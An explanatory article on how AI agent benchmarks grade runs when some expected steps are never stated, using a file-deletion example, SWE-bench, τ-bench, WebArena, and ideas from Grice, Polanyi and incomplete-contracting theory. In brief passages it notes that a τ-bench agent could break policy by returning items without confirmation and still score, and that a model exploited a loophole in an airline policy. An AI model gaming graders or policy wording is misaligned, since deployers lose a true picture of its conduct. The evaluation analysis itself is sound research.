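# Judging whether an AI agent did a task correctly when some expected steps were never written down

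## How an agent's work is graded

An AI agent is a computer program that uses a language model to carry out a task by taking actions, such as searching files, editing code, clicking through web pages or changing database records. It reads the result of each action before choosing the next. Developers, buyers and researchers measure agents on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks with a rule for deciding whether each attempt succeeded. The rule is simple to write when the person who sets a task has spelled out everything that matters, but people rarely do. Someone who asks an agent to clear out a folder, for example, expects it not to destroy the only copy of a contract, and would find it odd to have to say so. An agent that frees the space but deletes the contract has followed the instructions as written. Whether it did the task correctly depends on whether unstated expectations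 count as part of the task, and a benchmark's designers have to decide that before they can publish a score.

### The parts of an evaluation

An evaluation starts with a request, which is the text and instructions that the agent receives, including any written policy. The intended task is everything the requester wanted, written or not: the goal, the context and the limits on how the agent may reach the goal. The request and the intended task differ partly because of tacit steps, which are actions that the requester or the evaluator expects on the way to the result but that the request does not state.

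One attempt by an agent at a task is a run. A run leaves behind a transcript, the full record of messages, tool calls (the commands through which the agent acts) and tool results. It also leaves an end state, the condition of the files, database or website afterwards. Transcript and end state can disagree. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers from the company that makes the Claude models, gives the case of an agent that tells a customer "Your flight has been booked" when what matters is whether the database holds a reservation. (The guide's own words for a run and an end state are "trial" and "outcome".)

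A language model cannot click or delete anything without software that passes on its commands and returns the results, so a test of an agent evaluates the model and that software together. In *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, El Filali and Bedar (2026) conclude that a failed run may reflect an ambiguous task or a broken test set-up rather than a lack of ability.

A grader assigns a verdict to the agent's run. The person who writes the grader often bases it on a reference solution, which is a solution already known to be acceptable, or at least tests it on one. Anthropic recommends writing a reference solution for every task to prove that the task is solvable and that the grader accepts at least one correct answer. This doesn't show whether the grader will accept correct answers that differ from the reference solution.

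### Code, models and people

A grader can be code, a language model or a person. Code can compare strings, run tests, query a database or search the transcript for a particular command. It is fast and cheap and gives the same result every time, but it rejects valid answers in a form its author did not foresee. For the flight booking, a few lines of code can look up the reservation.

Code is less useful for judging whether the agent explained the fare rules clearly. Evaluators often give that job to a second language model, usually with a rubric, which is a written list of criteria that the model judges one by one. A model can handle free text and many routes to the same answer. However, its verdicts can change from one reading to the next, and El Filali and Bedar point out that they reflect the judging model's biases and failings. Evaluators check the models' verdicts against those of human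 experts. The experts are too slow and expensive to read every run, so they mostly calibrate the other graders.

A grader can judge the outcome, meaning the end state or final product, or the process, meaning the steps in the transcript. Code or a person can do either. Anthropic advises engineers to lean towards grading outcomes, because agents regularly find valid approaches that the test's designers did not anticipate, and a grader that requires a fixed sequence of tool calls would mark down those approaches. Yet the sample grader for a customer refund in Anthropic's guide requires a call that verifies the customer's identity, and the refund record alone would not show whether the agent made that call. The sample is meant to illustrate the types of check available, but few companies would want to omit the identity check.

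### Three benchmarks

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) tests software repair with 2,294 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. Each problem comes with a reference solution, which is the fix that the project's developers accepted. The agent receives the problem report and the code as it stood before the fix, and writes a patch (a file of edits). The grader applies the patch and runs unit tests (small programs that each check one behaviour) that came with the developers' fix and that the agent has not seen. The patch succeeds only if it passes the tests that failed before the developers' fix and passed after it, and the tests that already passed still do. The patch may differ from the reference solution as long as the tests pass.

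*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) tests an agent on customer service for a shop or an airline. The agent gets a written policy, tools for reading and changing a database, and a customer played by a second language model. When the conversation ends, code compares the database with a single correct final version and searches the agent's messages for the facts the customer needed. A run scores 1 if both are right and 0 otherwise. In one task, the customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange two other items. If only one of these is possible, the customer prefers the one that saves more money, but wants to know how much each would save. The run passes if the return is the only change to the database and the agent's messages contain 54.04 and 41.64.

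Comparing the agent's final database with the expected one is fair only if no other final database could be correct, and Yao and colleagues put most of their effort into ensuring this. They rewrote each customer's instructions until they were certain that no ambiguity remained, running every retail task more than 40 times and inspecting the ones that agents rarely passed. They also note that an agent could break the written policy by issuing a return without the customer's explicit confirmation and still earn a 1. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), the successor to their benchmark, gives task writers more kinds of check to choose from, including one that searches the transcript for each expected action.

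*WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) tests agents on working copies of an online shop, a discussion forum, a code-hosting site and a shop's administration pages. When the task is to answer a question, the agent's answer is compared with an annotated one. The two must be identical, or the answer must contain certain words, or a language model must judge that they mean the same, so that "2 hour 58 minutes" counts as "2h58min". When the task is to change something, a program fetches the relevant page or database record and searches it for the expected content. For example, if the agent must post a question about needing a car in New York, the program checks that the latest post has an address in the forum's "nyc" section and that its text includes "a car in NYC". Zhou and colleagues preferred this to comparing the agent's actions with a recorded sequence, because most tasks of any complexity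 can be done correctly in several ways. A later release, WebArena-Verified, keeps the setting but has audited tasks and deterministic evaluators, according to *Step-level Optimization for Efficient Computer-use Agents* (2026).

### One deletion, several verdicts

Suppose a user tells an agent, "Delete old documents to free up space." The user expects the agent to check that backups exist before it deletes anything, but doesn't say so. This example is adapted from *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026), a benchmark of unstated requirements. Suppose also that the folder holds twenty old documents. Eighteen have copies on a backup drive, and the other two exist only in the folder. The agent can check for a copy of any file by querying the backup service or by looking on the drive.

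Three evaluators each write a code grader for this task. The first passes a run if free disk space has grown by two gigabytes. The second passes a run if the two documents without copies are still there. The third reads the transcript and passes a run if the agent queried the backup service before its first deletion. Here is how five possible runs would be graded, assuming each frees enough space.

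| What the agent did | Space grader | File grader | Check grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleted all twenty without looking at the backups | pass | fail | fail |
| Queried the backup service, then deleted the eighteen with copies | pass | pass | pass |
| Queried the backup service, ignored the answer, deleted all twenty | pass | fail | pass |
| Opened the backup drive, compared the files, deleted the eighteen with copies | pass | pass | fail |
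| Deleted the ten largest without looking; all ten happened to have copies | pass | pass | fail |

Only the agent that queried the service and acted on the answer satisfies every evaluator. Whether the other runs pass depends on which evaluator wrote the grader.

Some of these verdicts are wrong. A false pass is a verdict of success on a run that did not do the intended task. The space grader passes the agent that deleted all twenty documents without checking, even though the user did not want to lose the two that had no copies. Grading steps does not by itself prevent false passes, since the check grader passes the agent that asked about the backups and ignored the answer. A false fail is a verdict of failure on a run that did do the intended task. The check grader fails the agent that opened the backup drive because it did not use the expected command, although it found out what the user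 would have wanted it to.

The space grader can also fail an agent that did the task correctly. The user didn't say how much space to free, so the grader's author had to choose an amount. If the author had taken that amount from a reference solution that deleted all twenty documents, the careful agents would have failed because they left two in place. A grader nearly always has to be more specific than the request, and whatever it adds can be wrong. The file grader, used alone, would pass an agent that deleted nothing. In practice evaluators combine such conditions, which closes some of these gaps, but they still have to decide which conditions to include.

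Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, call the property that these graders lack outcome validity. It requires a positive verdict if and only if the agent succeeded at the task, so both false passes and false fails violate it. The definition is sound, but it assumes that someone has already decided what counts as success. Measuring outcomes objectively does not settle that question. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) credits tau-bench's database comparison with removing subjectivity from the assessment of outcomes, which is true once there is a target to compare with. The space grader and the file grader are just as objective, yet they disagree about two of the five runs.

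The hard case is the last row of the table, where the agent deleted ten documents without looking and happened to lose nothing irreplaceable. If the user wanted only to free up space without losing anything irreplaceable, the agent did the task, and the check grader's verdict is a false fail. If the user also wanted the agent not to risk the documents, the agent skipped part of the task, and the file grader's verdict is a false pass. Which verdict is wrong depends on what the user asked for, and an evaluator can't determine that from the disk and the transcript, which are the same in both cases.

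Running an agent more times does not necessarily reveal a skipped step. Yao and colleagues measure consistency with pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all of *k* independent runs at the same task. With *c* successes in *n* runs, the estimate for a task is C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*), the share of all possible groups of *k* runs that contain only successes, and this is averaged over the tasks. An agent that succeeds three times in four will succeed in three runs in a row only about 42% of the time. But each run starts from the same database or the same disk. If every old document on that disk has a backup, an agent that never checks for backups can pass the file grader on every run. Zhu and colleagues would attribute this to a lack of task validity, their condition that an agent should be able to solve a task if and only if it has the ability under test. An evaluator who wants to learn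 from the end state whether agents check for backups has to include some documents that lack them, and so must already have decided that checking is part of the job.

Deciding which unwritten steps belong to the deletion task, and who gets to say so, is harder than checking whether the agent did them. The user has the best claim to know what they wanted, but may mistake a private habit for something everyone does. Whoever writes the grader has to list conditions, and may have taken them from the one solution they had. A systems administrator could report what careful administrators do before deleting files, which is evidence that neither the user nor the grader's writer has. The agent has to guess what all three would say from a one-sentence request and a disk full of documents.

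## Why expected steps go unsaid

The user who wanted more disk space could have added "check for backups first" to the request, and the three evaluators would have had less to disagree about. People leave out steps like this for at least five reasons. The step may seem too obvious to mention, or it may be a convention everyone in the office knows. An expert may do it without being able to describe it. Sometimes nobody foresaw the situation that calls for it, and sometimes the requester has never thought about how the work is done. The reasons matter because they differ in who, if anyone, could have written the step down.

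### Too obvious to mention

Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, treats conversation as a cooperative activity in which people give each other as much information as the purpose requires and no more. In his comparison, someone mending a car who needs four screws expects a helper to hand over four, not two or six. A user who asks for a clear-out leaves out "but keep the only copy of the contract" because any sensible helper would keep it.

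Grice wasn't sure about the rule against saying more than is needed, since saying too much might only waste time. But he also noted that listeners may look for a point in the extra information and be misled. If a manager tells an administrator to check the backups before a routine clear-out, the administrator could reasonably wonder whether last night's backup failed. Spelling out an obvious step can therefore mislead people as well as take time.

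Listeners fill in what a speaker leaves out by assuming the speaker is trying to be helpful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Paul Grice* gives his example of a driver who says she is low on petrol and hears there is a station around the corner. The reply would be irrelevant if the station were closed, so she infers it is open. The other person can cancel the inference by adding "but I don't know whether it is open". Similarly, the expectation about backups stands unless the user cancels it, for example by writing "and don't worry about backups".

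Asking people what they want doesn't reliably reveal expectations this basic. *Attractive Quality and Must-Be Quality* (Kano, Seraku and colleagues, 1984), a paper on how customers judge products, uses the term "must-be" for qualities that customers take for granted and notice only when they are missing. Kano's questionnaire asks customers how they would feel if a feature were present and if it were absent, and the feature counts as must-be if they answer "no feeling" to the first question and "do not like" to the second. An article in the market-research magazine Quirk's calls this pair of answers nonsensical, because someone with no feeling about a feature shouldn't mind losing it. That may be a fair complaint about the questionnaire, but the answers describe the backup check rather well, because a user feels nothing in particular about a contract that is still in the folder and is furious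 if it has gone.

### Conventions that insiders know

Suppose the user's office never deletes files whose names begin with "LH", because its lawyers use those letters to mark documents that a court may ask for. Everyone there learned this in their first week, so nobody puts it in a request. An outsider with good sense would know not to delete the only copy of a contract, but they couldn't work out this rule from good sense alone.

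Large software companies have many such rules. *Knowledge Activation* (Bakal, 2026) lists deployment procedures, compliance policies and team conventions that exist only as "tribal knowledge". Bakal argues that agents cope better with open-source projects partly because their training data include open-source conventions but not a private company's. He compares agents to newly hired engineers, who spend weeks guessing, breaking unstated rules and taking up senior colleagues' time with corrections. An agent, he says, goes through the same cycle within one session. Bakal works at Yahoo and is promoting his own system for supplying this knowledge, and he did not measure whether the comparison holds.

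In *PRAXIS*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examine an agent's failure on KoCo-Bench, a benchmark of programming tasks from specialised projects. The task was to write a function that sets up a retrieval engine, which is software that finds relevant text passages for a language model. The agent's code ran without error but failed every test because it broke two rules that nobody had written down.

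One rule was that passages had to go into the same template (a fixed form of words) as users' questions. A retrieval engine converts each passage and question into a list of numbers, then looks for passages whose lists are close to the question's. This project's code put every question into the template before converting it, so the comparison would be less accurate if the passages were not in the template too. The agent converted the passages as they were, which the conversion tool's specification allowed. The other rule was that the function had to register its connection to the language model in a shared directory, where other parts of the program would look for it. The agent gave the connection to the engine but did not register it, so the other parts switched to a default model without reporting an error.

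Neither rule appeared in the task description or in the code's comments and documents. From this case and others, Jiang and colleagues draw three properties of what they call tacit knowledge. First, it is latent, meaning that people discover it when they try to build something and fail, and seldom by reading. Second, it is dispersed. The rule about the directory belongs to no single function, because the function that registers the connection and those that look it up must all follow it. Third, an agent that lacks the knowledge does not notice. In the transcript, the agent never searched for either rule or showed any sign of suspecting a gap, and it submitted its work with confidence.

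Reading the code can reveal such rules. The agent had access to every file in the project, including the code that put questions into the template and the code that looked up connections in the directory. A developer who had read those parts would have had reason to suspect both rules. Results from a system built by Jiang and colleagues also suggest that much of what the agent had been missing was in the code. The system has the agent practise by rewriting existing functions, turns the differences between its attempts and the originals into notes, and shows it the relevant notes when it opens the code they concern. This help raised the share of tasks solved from 19.1% to 32.1%. When the researchers skipped the practice and had the notes drawn directly from the source code, the agent still solved 27.5%. The percentages fit a set of 131 tasks, which would make the difference six tasks.

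Having the source code did not help the agent much. In an earlier experiment, the researchers gave it the code of every component used in the correct solution, and the share of tasks it solved rose only from 19.1% to about 23%. Adding the agent's own summaries of those components brought a relative gain of just 4.8%. The agent could read the code without identifying which facts in it would matter.

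This makes the failure to notice the most troublesome of the three properties. Developers often want an agent to ask when it is unsure, which helps when the agent can tell two readings of a request apart, but not when it doesn't notice that anything is unclear. The evidence is limited, since Jiang and colleagues describe only one such transcript in detail, but the same reasoning applies to people, who don't ask about a rule they have no reason to suspect exists.

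### What experts cannot put into words

An experienced archivist who clears out the same folder might keep a scruffy draft because it looks like something people will want back. She may not be able to say what makes it look that way. Polanyi wrote in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". His example is a familiar face, which we can pick out among a million others without being able to say how.

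This differs from the template rule, which a developer on the project could have explained in one sentence. Both are called tacit, but the sociologist Harry Collins separates them in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010). He calls knowledge relational when people could state it but don't, perhaps because they are keeping it secret, assume that everyone has it or don't realise that it matters. Knowledge of the template rule and the "LH" files is relational.

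Somatic knowledge is in the body. A cyclist can balance without knowing the physics, and reading about it would not keep a beginner upright. Collective knowledge belongs to a community, and Collins holds that people acquire it only by taking part in that community's life. Cycling in traffic requires some collective knowledge, because how closely to pass and when to give way depend on local custom.

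Little of what people expect from an agent on a computer is somatic knowledge. The archivist's judgement is probably a mixture of the other two kinds. If a colleague pressed her, she might realise that she keeps drafts with handwritten comments, and that rule could go into the next request. Her sense of what this office will consider important is harder to put into words. Language models are an awkward case for Collins because they have never taken part in a community's life but still pick up many conventions from text, as Bakal observes about open-source code. How much of the rest they can learn from text is an open question.

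### Cases nobody foresaw, and work nobody thought about

Suppose the backup service reports that every old document has a copy, but a fault last week left the copies unreadable. A careful person would open one or two copies before deleting the originals. The user had no reason to ask for this check because they had restored a file without trouble last month.

Lawyers and economists study this problem as incomplete contracting. A complete contract would specify what each party must do and receive in every possible circumstance. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, argue that designers of AI systems, like the parties to a contract, cannot specify all of this. Their example is a seemingly complete agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. The parties don't intend it to require delivery if a hurricane has wiped out the crop, or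 payment if the peas are rotten.

Contracts can have gaps for reasons other than oversight, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield collect several from the economic literature. Thinking through unlikely cases and drafting terms for them may take more effort than it is worth, and some terms are useless because no court could check whether the parties had kept them. The parties may also leave a matter open because they expect to renegotiate when they know more or to let a judge settle it. A user who can watch an agent work and correct it partway through has similar reasons to write a short request.

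That strategy is riskier in a benchmark, where a grader takes the judge's place, because whoever writes a code grader usually has to decide the case before the run happens. A judge who hears about the hurricane can take it into account, but a program that checks for 100 pounds of peas can do so only if its author thought of hurricanes.

The remaining reason is that the user doesn't know the step exists, which is easy to confuse with a failure of foresight. On many computers, deleted files go to a trash folder and take up as much space as before until someone empties it. A user who doesn't know this has no view about the trash. Emptying it is an ordinary part of freeing up space, needed every time, but it also makes any mistake in the deletion permanent. If the agent asked in advance what to do about the trash, it would first have to explain the question. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe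 something similar among designers, who think of fetching coffee as one task when it is really two: getting the coffee and not harming anyone in the break room.

This user expected free disk space, but it is a stretch to say they expected the agent to empty the trash. Someone who understands disks knows that freeing the space requires emptying the trash. An evaluator who includes that step in a grader is relying on that person's knowledge, and the user may be surprised to learn that the step was part of the request.

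### Could an instruction ever be complete?

There is an old argument that no writer could close all the gaps, however much time, knowledge and imagination they had.

1. An instruction consists of a limited number of words, while the situations in which someone may have to apply it can differ without limit.
2. The person following it must therefore judge what the words require in each situation.
3. The writer can add a further instruction about how to make that judgement.
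4. That instruction also consists of words, and the follower must judge what those require.
5. So the writer either goes on adding instructions for ever or stops at a point where the follower has to apply the words correctly without more guidance.

The instruction "Check for backups first" quickly needs qualifying. It leaves unclear whether a copy on the same disk counts, so the user can add that the copy must be on another device. That copy may be a year old when the document changed yesterday, so the user can add that it must be newer than the last change. But if someone opened the file yesterday and saved it without altering anything, a good copy will look out of date to the agent.

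In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein describes a teacher who shows a pupil how to keep adding two. The pupil does so correctly up to 1,000, then writes 1,004 and 1,008, believing that he is carrying on in the same way. All the examples he has seen are consistent with what he is doing. The teacher can offer another explanation, but the pupil can misapply that as well.

In *Studies in Ethnomethodology* (1967), the sociologist Harold Garfinkel describes asking students to write down an ordinary conversation on one side of a page and, on the other, what the speakers had understood each other to mean. In one conversation, a husband tells his wife that their son put a penny in a parking meter without being picked up. Explaining this requires adding details such as that the boy is four and had previously been too short to reach. Garfinkel kept asking for fuller explanations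 until the students gave up, complaining that the task was impossible because everything they wrote needed explaining in turn. He concluded that agreements carry an unwritten "et cetera" clause, which covers whatever the parties would later treat as having been part of the agreement all along, including things neither had thought of.

Even a detailed plan leaves things unsaid. In *Plans and Situated Actions* (1987), the anthropologist Lucy Suchman studied people using a photocopier with a built-in help system, whose designers had assumed that users work by carrying out a plan. She compares a plan to a canoeist's intended route through rapids. The route helps the canoeist get into a good position, but once in the rapids, the canoeist has to respond to the current. Similarly, a user who gives an agent ten numbered steps still leaves it to work out what each step means in the folder it finds.

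The argument is sound, but it shows only that some gap will always remain, not that any particular gap must. The user could still have typed four more words about backups. The argument is also weaker where someone has limited the situations that can arise. τ-bench gives its agent a fixed set of tools and a small artificial shop, which made it possible to rewrite the customers' instructions until only one final database was correct.

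### Enough for a particular reader

An instruction can be good without being complete, as long as it is enough for the people it is meant for. Wittgenstein says that a signpost is in order if it serves its purpose in normal circumstances, and no signpost explains that travellers should follow the pointed end. In Grice's theory of meaning, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains it, speakers rely on their audience to recognise what they intend. For example, a driver who flashes her headlights at an oncoming car at night counts on the other driver to work out that his lights are off.

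Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply this idea to work. An employer hires someone to carry boxes across a room and pays her for each box. After they agree on terms, a vase appears in her path. She walks around it, although the contract doesn't mention vases, because she knows she might have to pay for the breakage, lose the job or feel ashamed. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes will ignore the vase. The employer could leave so much out of the contract because he knew when he hired the worker that she would reason this way. The same shared background limits what he can demand, since nobody would expect her to finish the job if he locked her out.

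Whether a request is complete depends on who reads it. The same request to delete old documents may be enough for a colleague of ten years but too little for a contractor on their first day.

Unlike the robot, an agent built on a language model has learned from a vast amount of writing by people who care about vases and backups, so a user can often leave the obvious unsaid. But unlike the colleague, it is an outsider to the office with the "LH" files and to the project with the retrieval template. The user may not notice this, because the agent replies with the same ease whether or not it knows what is expected. A contractor knows when they are new to a job and can ask whether there is anything they should know. The agent in Jiang and colleagues' case needed the same kind of information but did not ask for it.

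The requester can deal with this by writing for an outsider or by giving the agent a way to find out what insiders know. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield favour the second approach. They think building a community's norms into a machine is as hopeless as writing a complete contract, because the right action changes with the setting. If the boxes hold equipment for trauma patients, nobody cares about a broken vase, unless the patients regard it as sacred. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that AI systems will need to be able to consult norms beyond their instructions, as the worker does. The conjecture was about systems that learn from a numerical reward, but it fits the KoCo-Bench result, where the agent did better once it received the project's conventions while working on the code they governed.

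The rule that a request need only say enough for its audience gives an evaluator little guidance when members of that audience disagree. Two experienced administrators may disagree about whether last month's copy is recent enough to count as a backup. The evaluator then needs a test of what a competent reader could have inferred from the request and its context.

### What someone can write down

Any single obvious step is easy to write down, but there are far too many to list, and people tend to think of one only after somebody has skipped it. A user who asks an agent to clean up a folder could tell it to keep the only copy of a contract, but could just as easily tell it to keep the folder itself, leave other users' files alone and not format the disk.

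Insider conventions are better candidates for writing down, since there are fewer of them and outsiders can't work them out. Each note that Jiang and colleagues collected records when a rule applies, what it requires, the evidence for it and the system's confidence level. Two engineers rated 75 of the notes at an average of 4.28 out of 5 for truthfulness, but only 3.62 for how easily a reader could trace the evidence. Most recorded business rules or facts about how parts of the program fit together, but 4% recorded only style preferences. A method that learns from differences between the agent's code and the original can mistake the original author's habits for rules.

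Many developers now keep a file of instructions for agents alongside their code, but these files don't always help. Bakal cites one study in which they cut agents' running time by 28%, and another in which they lowered the success rate and raised costs by more than 20%. Developers who keep such files also mostly leave out their expectations about security and governance. In a survey of 2,303 files that Bakal cites, only 14.5% specified constraints on security and governance.

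A user who has never thought about the trash folder can't write down the step that involves it, but anyone who looks after computers can. Users can record an unforeseen case once it has happened. After the fault in the backup service, the user can add "open a few of the copies to make sure they work" to every later request. But that instruction won't help with the next unforeseen fault. For that, the user can at most write a general aim, such as not losing anything irreplaceable, or name someone to ask.

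The archivist's judgement is the hardest to write down. Questioning her may bring out some of it, such as her habit of keeping drafts with handwritten comments. She can convey the rest only by going through the files and saying which ones she would keep, and experts often discover some of their own criteria only while grading. A user who wants an agent to clear out the folder as the archivist would can give it her past decisions to learn from, but she will still need to check what it deleted.

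## Stated, implied and incidental requirements

Suppose a systems administrator clears out the folder of old documents, and an evaluator keeps her work as the reference solution. She queries the backup service, deletes the eighteen documents that have copies and leaves the other two. She starts with the largest file and saves a list of what she removed. The evaluator has to decide which parts of her solution to require in every other run. The user asked for the deletion and would expect the two documents without copies to be kept, though the request didn't mention them. Nobody needs the list or cares which file she deleted first.

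The deletion is a stated requirement, keeping the two documents is an implied one, and the list and the order are incidental. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) give a formal account of these classes in *TESTJACK*, which describes a system that re-examines agents' code after it has passed a benchmark's tests. (This is Shuangjie Yao, not the Yao of τ-bench.) The system uses the distinction to avoid failing a run for something the request didn't require.

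A requirement is stated if a reader can quote the clause of the request that contains it. It is implied if it follows from the request together with the documented behaviour of the software the agent is changing. Anything else the reference solution does is incidental, and it is a mistake for a grader to enforce it.

These definitions cover what a finished program does. They also apply to steps such as a backup check if we count what the agent did along the way as "behaviour" and substitute the disk and the backup service for the software project.

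### Three nested sets

Yao and colleagues describe a task with three sets of behaviours. B(T) contains what the tests check, B(P) what the request (the "prompt") requires, and B(G) what the reference solution (the "ground truth") does. They assume that each set lies inside the next:

B(T) ⊆ B(P) ⊆ B(G)

The symbol ⊆ means that everything in the set on the left is also in the set on the right. Tests check only part of what the request requires, and a correct reference solution does all of it. The reference solution's set is the largest because a real solution has to make choices that the request leaves open. For example, the user didn't say which order to delete the files in, but the administrator had to delete one of them first.

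A run that passes the tests is certain to agree with the request only on B(T). Any false pass therefore comes from the gap B(P) \ B(T), which holds the behaviours that the request requires and the tests don't check. (The backslash means "without".) The gap B(G) \ B(P) holds the incidental behaviours, where a run can differ from the reference solution without being wrong. So whatever the reference solution does and the tests don't check falls into three parts:

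B(G) \ B(T) = (stated but unchecked) ∪ (implied but unchecked) ∪ (incidental)

The space grader passes a run if free disk space has grown by two gigabytes. It doesn't check that the deleted files were old or that they were documents, both of which the user stated, or that the two documents without copies survived, which the user implied. It also ignores the list and the order, as it should, because they are incidental.

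Which requirements count as implied depends on who is reading the request. Yao and colleagues use Δ(P) for the behaviours that the requester meant to imply but that a reader can't infer from the request, and they call a request underspecified if there are any. For example, an office might have a rule against deleting files whose names begin with "LH". If the agent has never heard of the rule, keeping those files belongs to Δ(P). The user considers it an implied requirement, but the agent sees only a quirk of whoever last cleared out the folder.

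### When the sets don't nest

When a test requires something the request doesn't, B(T) is no longer inside B(P). Anthropic gives an example from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of tasks that agents carry out through typed commands. If a task asks for a script without specifying where to save it, and the tests check only one location, an agent can write a good script and still fail. This is a false fail, because the tests treat an incidental choice as a requirement. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an audit of the benchmark SWE-bench Pro, calls such tests overly strict.

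The reference solution can also fall short of the request, so that B(P) is not inside B(G). Suppose the administrator had carelessly deleted all twenty documents. If an auditor wrote a test that checked whether the two documents without copies survived, the reference solution would fail it. TestJack discards any test that the reference solution fails, so it would discard this good test, and the careless runs would still pass. A benchmark's own tests can also contradict the reference solution, but benchmark builders usually rule this out by running the tests on it before release.

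Evaluators can close the gap between the request and the reference solution by using the reference solution as the request. *Building to the Test* (2026) describes an experiment in which an agent received a working data table built with React, a toolkit for web pages, and had to reproduce its behaviour in Angular, another toolkit. The researchers compared the two versions with 222 hidden tests. Since the correct behaviour is whatever the original does, no observable behaviour is incidental. But an agent that fixed a bug in the original would be wrong by this rule, and few users can supply a finished copy of what they want.

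### The backup check in four situations

A step can be in the request or missing from it, and the grader can enforce the step or ignore it. The table shows what happens in each of the four combinations to an agent that deletes old documents without checking for backups.

| | The grader enforces the check | The grader ignores the check |
|---|---|---|
| **The request includes the check:** "Check for backups, then delete old documents." | The run fails, and rightly, because the agent ignored an instruction. | The run passes if it frees enough space. This is a false pass. |
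| **The request leaves it out:** "Delete old documents to free up space." | The run fails. This is fair if the check is implied and unfair if it is only the evaluator's habit. | The run passes if it frees enough space. This is right if the check is incidental and wrong if it is implied. |

Anyone can tell whether the verdict is right by reading the request and the transcript, as long as the request includes the check. If the request leaves it out, the right verdict depends on whether the check is implied or incidental.

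Sirdeshmukh and Wetter deliberately put their benchmark in the bottom left cell. One sample criterion in their rubric is "Agent verified backup status before deletion", and the agent meets it by calling the backup service's status command before any deletion. Verifying the backups and using that command to do it are different requirements. A careful person would expect the agent to verify the backups, but might also accept it opening the backup drive and looking. The difference doesn't matter in a small simulated world with a handful of possible actions, where the status command may be the only way to check. On a real computer, requiring the command would wrongly fail agents that verified the backups another way.

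### The letter, the wish and the inference

Evaluators who disagree about the bottom row may be judging correctness by different standards: the literal wording of the request, what the requester wanted, or what a competent worker would have inferred.

The argument for judging an agent by the literal request is that its wording is the only thing the requester, the agent and the evaluator all have. Nobody can add a condition after seeing the result. It also makes the person who knows what they want responsible for stating it clearly, and there is evidence that doing so helps. *How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which people who had to write down constraints, edge cases, things the program must not do and similar obligations got code with 47.2% fewer failures. Failures tied to obligations that would otherwise have gone unstated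 fell the most. Participants who didn't write these down overestimated how correct their code was by about 23 percentage points.

But judging by the letter of the request passes an agent that deletes the only copy of a contract. It can also fail an agent that breaks a rule's wording but serves its purpose. In one task that Yao and colleagues audited, the request allowed cookies marked "Secure" to travel only over HTTPS, the encrypted form of ordinary web traffic. One agent's code also sent them over encrypted WebSocket connections, which keep a channel open between a browser and a server. TestJack counted the run as wrong, which it was by the letter of the request, but the code still served the purpose of the mark, which is to keep cookies off unencrypted connections.

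A benchmark's designers can't always fix the problem by writing everything down either, because detailed descriptions can give away parts of the solution. *Between Spoilers and Guesswork* tests this on 68 tasks from SWE-bench Pro. The model DeepSeek V4 Flash solved 10.3% of them when given only the request, 29.4% when also given the names, locations and inputs of the functions that the hidden tests would use, and 72.1% when given descriptions of what the code should do as well. A language model had written those descriptions after seeing the reference solution, and a second model judged that they gave parts of it away. The size of the increase to 72.1% is uncertain, because DeepSeek made only one attempt per task in each condition and solved only 27.9% with similar descriptions in a different layout.

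The argument for judging by what the requester wanted is simpler, because it rests on the fact that the user has to live with the result. Whether the agent followed the instructions hardly matters to a user who has lost the contract, or to one who is delighted with the outcome. This standard works badly when the wish is a private habit. If a user always wants a spreadsheet of deleted files, sorted by client, but never mentions it, every agent would fail, and so would every human assistant.

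Judging a run is also harder when the people involved may want different things. Anthropic describes a flight-booking task from τ²-Bench in which its model Opus 4.5 found a loophole in the airline's policy. The run failed the evaluation as written, although Anthropic considers the result better for the customer. If the loophole was real, the agent followed the policy's wording and gave the customer what they wanted. But the airline, which had deployed the agent, presumably wanted something else.

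Judging an agent by what a competent worker would have inferred avoids both extremes. The agent is responsible for everything it could have worked out and nothing more, roughly as a new colleague would be. The "LH" files are the hard case for this standard. A competent outsider would delete them if they had backups that nobody had marked for the court, so a run that did the same would pass even though it left the office in trouble with a judge.

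The user's wish is the right standard for deciding whether they got what they needed, and "false pass" and "false fail" are defined against it. A benchmark usually aims to measure what an agent can do, and for that purpose the better standard is what a competent worker would have done. Failing to follow a rule that nobody could have discovered is not evidence about ability, so an evaluator using this standard must show that a competent worker could have discovered the unwritten rule.

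### How to tell whether a step is inferable

OpenAI calls a request underspecified if it omits requirements that hidden tests enforce and that are "not reasonably inferable". Its auditors looked at nearby code and the project's conventions before deciding, since these often answer questions that the request leaves open. This evidence is useful, but whoever is judging must still decide what counts as "reasonably" inferable. OpenAI's human reviewers could also see the reference solution, and knowing the answer tends to make a requirement look more obvious.

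Anthropic's test is whether "two domain experts would independently reach the same pass/fail verdict". The test is more useful if the experts see only the request and what the agent did, not the grader's rule. Two people applying the space grader's threshold will agree about every run, including the one that deleted the contract. Anthropic adds that the experts should be able to pass the task themselves and that everything the grader checks should be clear from the task description. Two administrators would probably agree that an agent should look for backups, but neither would guess that it had to use one particular command.

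For Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, an agent must be able to discover an unstated requirement by exploring, without arbitrary tricks, and the requirement must reflect a shared expectation rather than a peculiarity of the scenario's author. Two independent experts review each scenario, and everyone must agree to keep it. At least one leading model must also meet every criterion, which is some evidence that the requirements are achievable. Two experts can still share a professional habit that most users don't have, and Sirdeshmukh and Wetter acknowledge that people of other cultures, ages and technical backgrounds may expect different things.

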